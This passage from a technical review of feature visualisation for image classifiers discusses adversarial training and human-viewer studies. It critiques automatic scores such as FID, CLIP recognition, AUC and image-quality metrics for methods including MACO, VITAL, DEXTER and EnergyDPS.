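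$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right],$$

where $L_\theta$ is the classification error on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta$ is the worst change of length at most $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon = 3$. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, this changes each value by less than 1% of its range.

Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on faint patterns. Suppose one clue to a class is a shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixel values, and another is a shift of 0.5 in each of 100. The first has a Euclidean length of 1 and the second a length of 5. A change of length 3 can erase the first clue but not the second, so adversarial training favours the second. Gradient ascent on the trained network should therefore favour bold patterns over static.

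Engstrom and colleagues maximised the activation of units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, without penalties or random transformations. When the network had ordinary training, the resulting images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. After adversarial training, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different photographs and from noise. The pattern also appeared in the real photographs that activated the unit most. When they stopped the search early, the starting photograph gained stripes or red limbs.

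The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference between their images is strong evidence that the static from a plain search depends on what the network has learned, as well as on the search and the architecture. Hand-designed limits improved the images from ordinary networks, but Engstrom and colleagues still found those images much harder to recognise.

They also found that images can look completely different to people and still have nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. A search could change one photograph almost invisibly and make its activations match those of another. An image can therefore produce natural activations in that layer without looking natural. In a network with adversarial training, the search couldn't get close to the target activations without changing the image a lot.

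Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 58%. It also applies the prior during training instead of during the search for an image. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a way to encourage networks to use features closer to those that people use. The optimised images therefore show features learned by the adversarially trained network, which may differ from those an ordinary network uses. Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on hidden units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so their success may not carry over to ordinary networks.

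Later work found that some of the difference between how networks process photographs and optimised images remains after adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues' theory suggests that adversarially trained networks should be easier to understand from their extremes, because resistance to small input changes is associated with a lower maximum rate of change in a function's output. In another adversarially trained ResNet-50, they found that photographs and optimised images activated units more similarly than in an ordinary network, and that for some units a photograph gave the highest activation. But a small classifier trained to separate Inception-V1's optimised images from photographs could still do this for this network's images with 99.2% accuracy.

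## Studies with human viewers and automatic image scores

Researchers have to study viewers to find out whether people learn anything true about a unit from its image, because measurements inside the network can't show this. They have tested whether viewers can predict how the unit will respond to new images, which can be checked against the unit's actual responses. They have also asked whether viewers can name what the image shows, or at least find it clear.

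A class term could make a unit's picture easier to name but make viewers worse at predicting how the unit responds. For example, if the picture for a unit that responds to snow also contains huskies and a sled, viewers can easily name it, but they may wrongly predict that the unit will stop responding when someone covers the dogs.

### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski et al. (2021) showed people images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Synthetic images made with Olah et al.'s method helped people answer correctly, but real photographs that strongly activated the unit helped more.

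That result doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at showing what causes a response. Two different photographs usually differ in many ways, so a viewer who wrongly believes that a bird unit responds to branches will still often choose correctly. Later in 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which knowing the cause should matter more:

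1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1.
2. Cover part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, and find the position that leaves the activation lowest and the one that leaves it highest.
3. Show a viewer both covered copies, along with nine reference images for the unit, and ask which copy the machine "favours".

The right answer is the copy in which the square hides less of what the unit responds to. Guessing gives 50%. Fifty online participants saw each kind of reference image, and two of the authors did the task with every kind:

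| Reference images | Online participants | Two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Some of each | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The ranges are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for synthetic images. Online participants did significantly better with each kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another.

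Most of the success doesn't depend on the reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer patch. For a rough estimate, suppose viewers can get the answer from the reference images in a share $k$ of trials, and otherwise do as well as people without any. Then $0.60 + 0.40k = 0.67$, so $k$ is about 0.18, or roughly one trial in six.

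People also drew different conclusions from the same synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.14 between participants who saw synthetic images, 0.33 between those who saw photographs and 0.28 between those who saw no reference images. The researchers suggest that people interpret photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar.

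Accuracy varied widely between units. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but they were close to chance on most units and clearly below it on one. They also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

The task is too coarse to test fine distinctions. On a 224-by-224 photograph, the square covers about 16% of the area, so it may hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. A viewer who had learned from a synthetic image that the unit responds only to the eye would gain little advantage in the task. The study is therefore good evidence that synthetic images give no large advantage over photographs, but weaker evidence that they reveal nothing extra about what causes a unit to respond.

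Fel and colleagues ran a similar study on MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image. They first tried much the same placement of the squares, but people without reference images were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. In the main study, one square again lowered the activation as much as possible, while the other covered a different object or a different part of the same object. They analysed data from 174 participants, using units from three networks.

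Participants did significantly better with MACO's images than with no images or with images from Olah and colleagues' method. The older method's images were not significantly better than no images. Compared with no images, MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 with its transparency map and 2.5 without it. If people were right 60% of the time without images, for example, that would rise to about 75% with the map and 79% without it. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than ResNet-50 or VGG16.

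However, all the units in this study were class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A viewer who recognises a peacock in the reference images can guess that covering the peacock will lower the score more than covering something else. Showing another group only the word "peacock" would have measured how much MACO's images add to the class name. The images may well have added something, because the name would help less when both squares covered parts of the same object.

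Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol and report that VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real photographs, did best. For class outputs, those photographs come from the class being visualised, so VITAL has an advantage if recognising the class is enough to score well.

### Naming and rating the images

The main VITAL study had 58 participants and three parts. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected it. In the second, they rated how closely images for a hidden unit matched crops of photographs that strongly activate it. In the third, they described an image for a class output without seeing the class name. A language model then turned the description and the name into vectors and measured their similarity.

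VITAL did best in all three parts. Görgün and colleagues report about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for other methods in the first two. In the third, the median similarity between the descriptions and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL. At the 5th percentile, the similarity was about 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the other methods.

Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the first part reveals the answer. The third avoids this, but still treats the class name as the correct description. If a classifier relied on flowers to recognise bees, a faithful image might contain only flowers, and a viewer who wrote "flowers" would get a low score. These two parts show that people can recognise a class in images based on photographs of that class, but not that they learned what the network uses to recognise it.

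The second part involves no class name, so it is more relevant to hidden units. But VITAL, unlike MACO, builds its images from the patches that activate a unit most, and the test compares those images with crops much like those patches. A method could also do well by copying background that the unit ignores. Görgün and colleagues say their participants had low confidence in some of VITAL's images for hidden units in ResNet-50.

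Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer to Salient ImageNet heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that matter to the classifier. Participants judged whether the images resembled the marked areas in perceptual features (shape, texture or colour), in conceptual features (meaning or context), or not at all.

Participants preferred DEXTER for conceptual features and DiffExplainer for perceptual ones, and they answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The chi-square test gave $\chi^2 = 15.36$ and $p = 0.032$, which fits a test with seven degrees of freedom. A simple comparison of two methods across three answers would give $p$ of about 0.0005, so the researchers may have used a finer breakdown of the answers. Both $p$-values are significant at the usual 5% level.

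The better method for explaining the classifier depends on the unit. DEXTER's words tend to name whole objects and settings, which suits a unit that responds to houses. DiffExplainer's perceptual similarity would be more useful for a unit that responds to mesh.

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published ratings for 100 randomly chosen transcoder features of DINOv3. They compared MACO, DiffExplainer and their own method, EnergyDPS. Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear):

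| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Published human average | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The unweighted averages of the four people's scores are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which differ from the published averages. Zhou and colleagues may have weighted the ratings, or one set of figures may contain a mistake. MACO is ahead of DiffExplainer in the unweighted averages but very slightly behind in the published ones.

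EnergyDPS's lead doesn't depend on this, because all six raters gave it their highest score. But its lead over MACO was only 0.13 for person 1 and 2.55 for person 3. With only four people, the average lead could easily have been much larger or smaller.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions agreed. They turned each description into a vector with CLIP and calculated how spread out the vectors were, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity ratings. The spread was smallest for EnergyDPS (0.25), followed by DiffExplainer (0.26) and MACO (0.29).

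The ratings and the agreement don't depend on whether the description is correct. Four clear pictures of sharks would deserve a 4 whichever feature they were meant to show, and everyone would describe them in much the same way. Guiding the images with a CLIP prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did in their shark experiment, could raise both the ratings and the agreement even if the feature has nothing to do with sharks.

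Researchers can check a description of a unit by testing whether the unit responds to what the description mentions. Carnemolla and colleagues did this for DEXTER's written reports by adding the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt, which increased the classifier's response. Zhou and colleagues could do the same with their raters' descriptions, for example by finding photographs that match "heart shapes" and measuring the feature's activation on them.

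### Scores that depend on a class name

Studies with viewers are slow and expensive, so most papers also use automatic scores. Three common ones are the classifier's accuracy, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and whether CLIP recognises the class.

Accuracy is the share of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class. Fel and colleagues use a variant called transferability, the accuracy of other classifiers on the same images. For example, VGG16 correctly classified 64% of the images that MACO made for the vision transformer FlexiViT, compared with 30% for the older Fourier method.

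FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the score compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared difference between the means of the photographs and the generated images, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. A lower FID is better. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in photographs. Generated images with a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation have an FID of 9. Generated images with the same mean as the photographs but a standard deviation of 0.5 have an FID of 2.25, because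 they vary too little.

The FID depends on which network supplies the features. For images made from a ConvNeXt classifier, Görgün and colleagues found that MACO had a better FID than the Fourier method with ResNet-50's features (370 against 454, where lower is better) but a slightly worse one with ConvNeXt's own features (63 against 60).

To compute CLIP's recognition score, Görgün and colleagues wrote 80 phrases for each ImageNet class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and averaged the phrases' CLIP vectors. CLIP then assigns each image to the class whose average is closest to the image's vector. The score is the share of images that CLIP assigns to the intended class.

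For ResNet-50's class outputs, the table lists the accuracy figures from the previous section alongside Görgün and colleagues' other two scores. It also includes DeepInversion, an older method that optimises the class score while matching stored statistics of the network's features.

| Images | ResNet-50's accuracy | FID | CLIP's recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Not reported | Not reported | 69% |
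| Fourier method | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |

DeepInversion's images have perfect accuracy on the classifier and the best FID, but CLIP recognises fewer than a third of them, so the classifier and CLIP rely on partly different evidence. VITAL's images score close to real photographs on CLIP, and for one vision transformer they score higher (68% against 65%).

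Automatic scores don't always match what people find readable. Görgün and colleagues thought MACO's images were easier to read at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels than at 224 by 224. But the larger size cut ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 29% to 2%, and CLIP's recognition from 13% to under 2%.

A more serious problem is that a method could do well on all three scores without examining the network. If it returned random photographs of the class, the classifier would usually recognise them, their FID from other photographs would be very low, and CLIP would recognise them about as often as any other photographs. But the choice of photographs would not depend on the network being studied, so they would reveal nothing about how that network works.

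VITAL does examine the network, but its use of photographs of the class probably accounts for much of its lead on these scores. Fel and colleagues noticed a related problem with image generators, and left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because such priors inevitably improve the FID.

An image can score badly even if it faithfully shows what the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on flowers to recognise bees, DiffExplainer's flowers for the "bee" output are a useful discovery, but CLIP would mark the image as wrong. Other classifiers that don't share this reliance might also reject it, which would lower the transferability score. Fel and colleagues accept that images showing a network's spurious features may score worse on their measures.

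For hidden units, the problem is worse, because there is no correct class to recognise. Suppose someone visualises the snow unit and uses "dog sled" as the intended class. Adding huskies and a sled to the picture would improve all three scores, although the unit responds only to snow. A class term rewards exactly this kind of addition, so these scores have the same weakness as the layer-by-layer similarity test. Fel and colleagues say that their own three scores, which are plausibility, FID and transferability, apply only to class outputs. (Plausibility is the distance between an image and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers.)

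### Scores that work for hidden units

Some scores use only the unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues used two of them on 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, comparing synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. If two synthetic images have activations of 4 and 6 and two photographs have 3 and 5, the synthetic image has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The second, the mean activation difference, compares the average activation on the synthetic images with the average on the photographs.

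| Method | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

VITAL's images activated the units slightly more than the best photographs did, while images from MACO and the Fourier method activated them less. This is surprising, because those two methods maximise the activation directly and VITAL doesn't. One possible reason is that they both use random crops and added noise, which also lowered the activation of class outputs in Fel and colleagues' tests.

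These scores aren't biased towards images of a recognisable class, but they also can't measure the distortion that a class term causes. In the shark experiment, for example, they would have changed very little.

Image-quality scores also need no class name. Zhou and colleagues used two, QualiCLIP and NRQM, which estimate how good a picture looks without comparing it to an original. They first adjusted each method to reach roughly the same activation on the 100 features. The last row is for EnergyDPS with a diffusion model trained only on faces:

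| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, faces only | 0.48 | 6.74 |

Zhou and colleagues' text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM as close to MACO's and above DiffExplainer's, but according to the figures it is close to DiffExplainer's and well above MACO's. NRQM and QualiCLIP rank MACO and DiffExplainer in opposite orders. EnergyDPS also led on both scores when they used features from an earlier and a later layer, although its QualiCLIP lead over MACO in the later layer was only 0.001.

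The last row suggests that these scores partly measure the quality of the image generator, and a high score may reflect only that. The diffusion model in that row was trained only on faces, so it is a poor choice for drawing candles or tennis courts, yet it beats MACO on both scores and almost matches the ImageNet model on NRQM.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER with DiffExplainer using CLIP-IQA, which rates an image by how well it fits opposing descriptions such as "good photo" and "bad photo". DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89, or 0.96 and 0.89 on a semantic version of the score. Both methods use diffusion models, so this comparison is less one-sided than one with MACO would be, but an image that looks good can still be misleading.

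The table compares how each kind of test would probably respond if a class term added huskies and a sled to the picture of the snow unit without changing the activation. These are predictions based on how the tests work, not published results.

| Test | Needs a class name? | Probable effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy, or CLIP's recognition | Yes | Better score |
| FID from photographs of the class | Yes | Better score |
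| AUC and mean activation difference | No | Little change |
| Image-quality scores | No | Depends on how well the objects look |
| Blind ratings of clarity | No | Better score |
| Predicting the unit's response | No | Worse if viewers think the dogs matter |

None of the published comparisons here isolates the effect of adding a class term. VITAL and MACO differ in their whole objective, DEXTER and DiffExplainer differ in how they write prompts, and EnergyDPS differs in its image prior from both methods it was compared with. Zimmermann and colleagues compared kinds of reference image, none of which had a class term in its objective.

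A viewer study could isolate the effect of the class objective by making two sets of images for the same hidden units, one with the objective and one without, using the same method and matching the activations. A different group of viewers would see each set. They would first describe the images, then predict each unit's response to new photographs in which the unit's feature and the class object appear separately, such as an empty ski slope and huskies on grass. If the class objective misleads people, the images made with it should be easier to describe but lead to more wrong predictions about these photographs.
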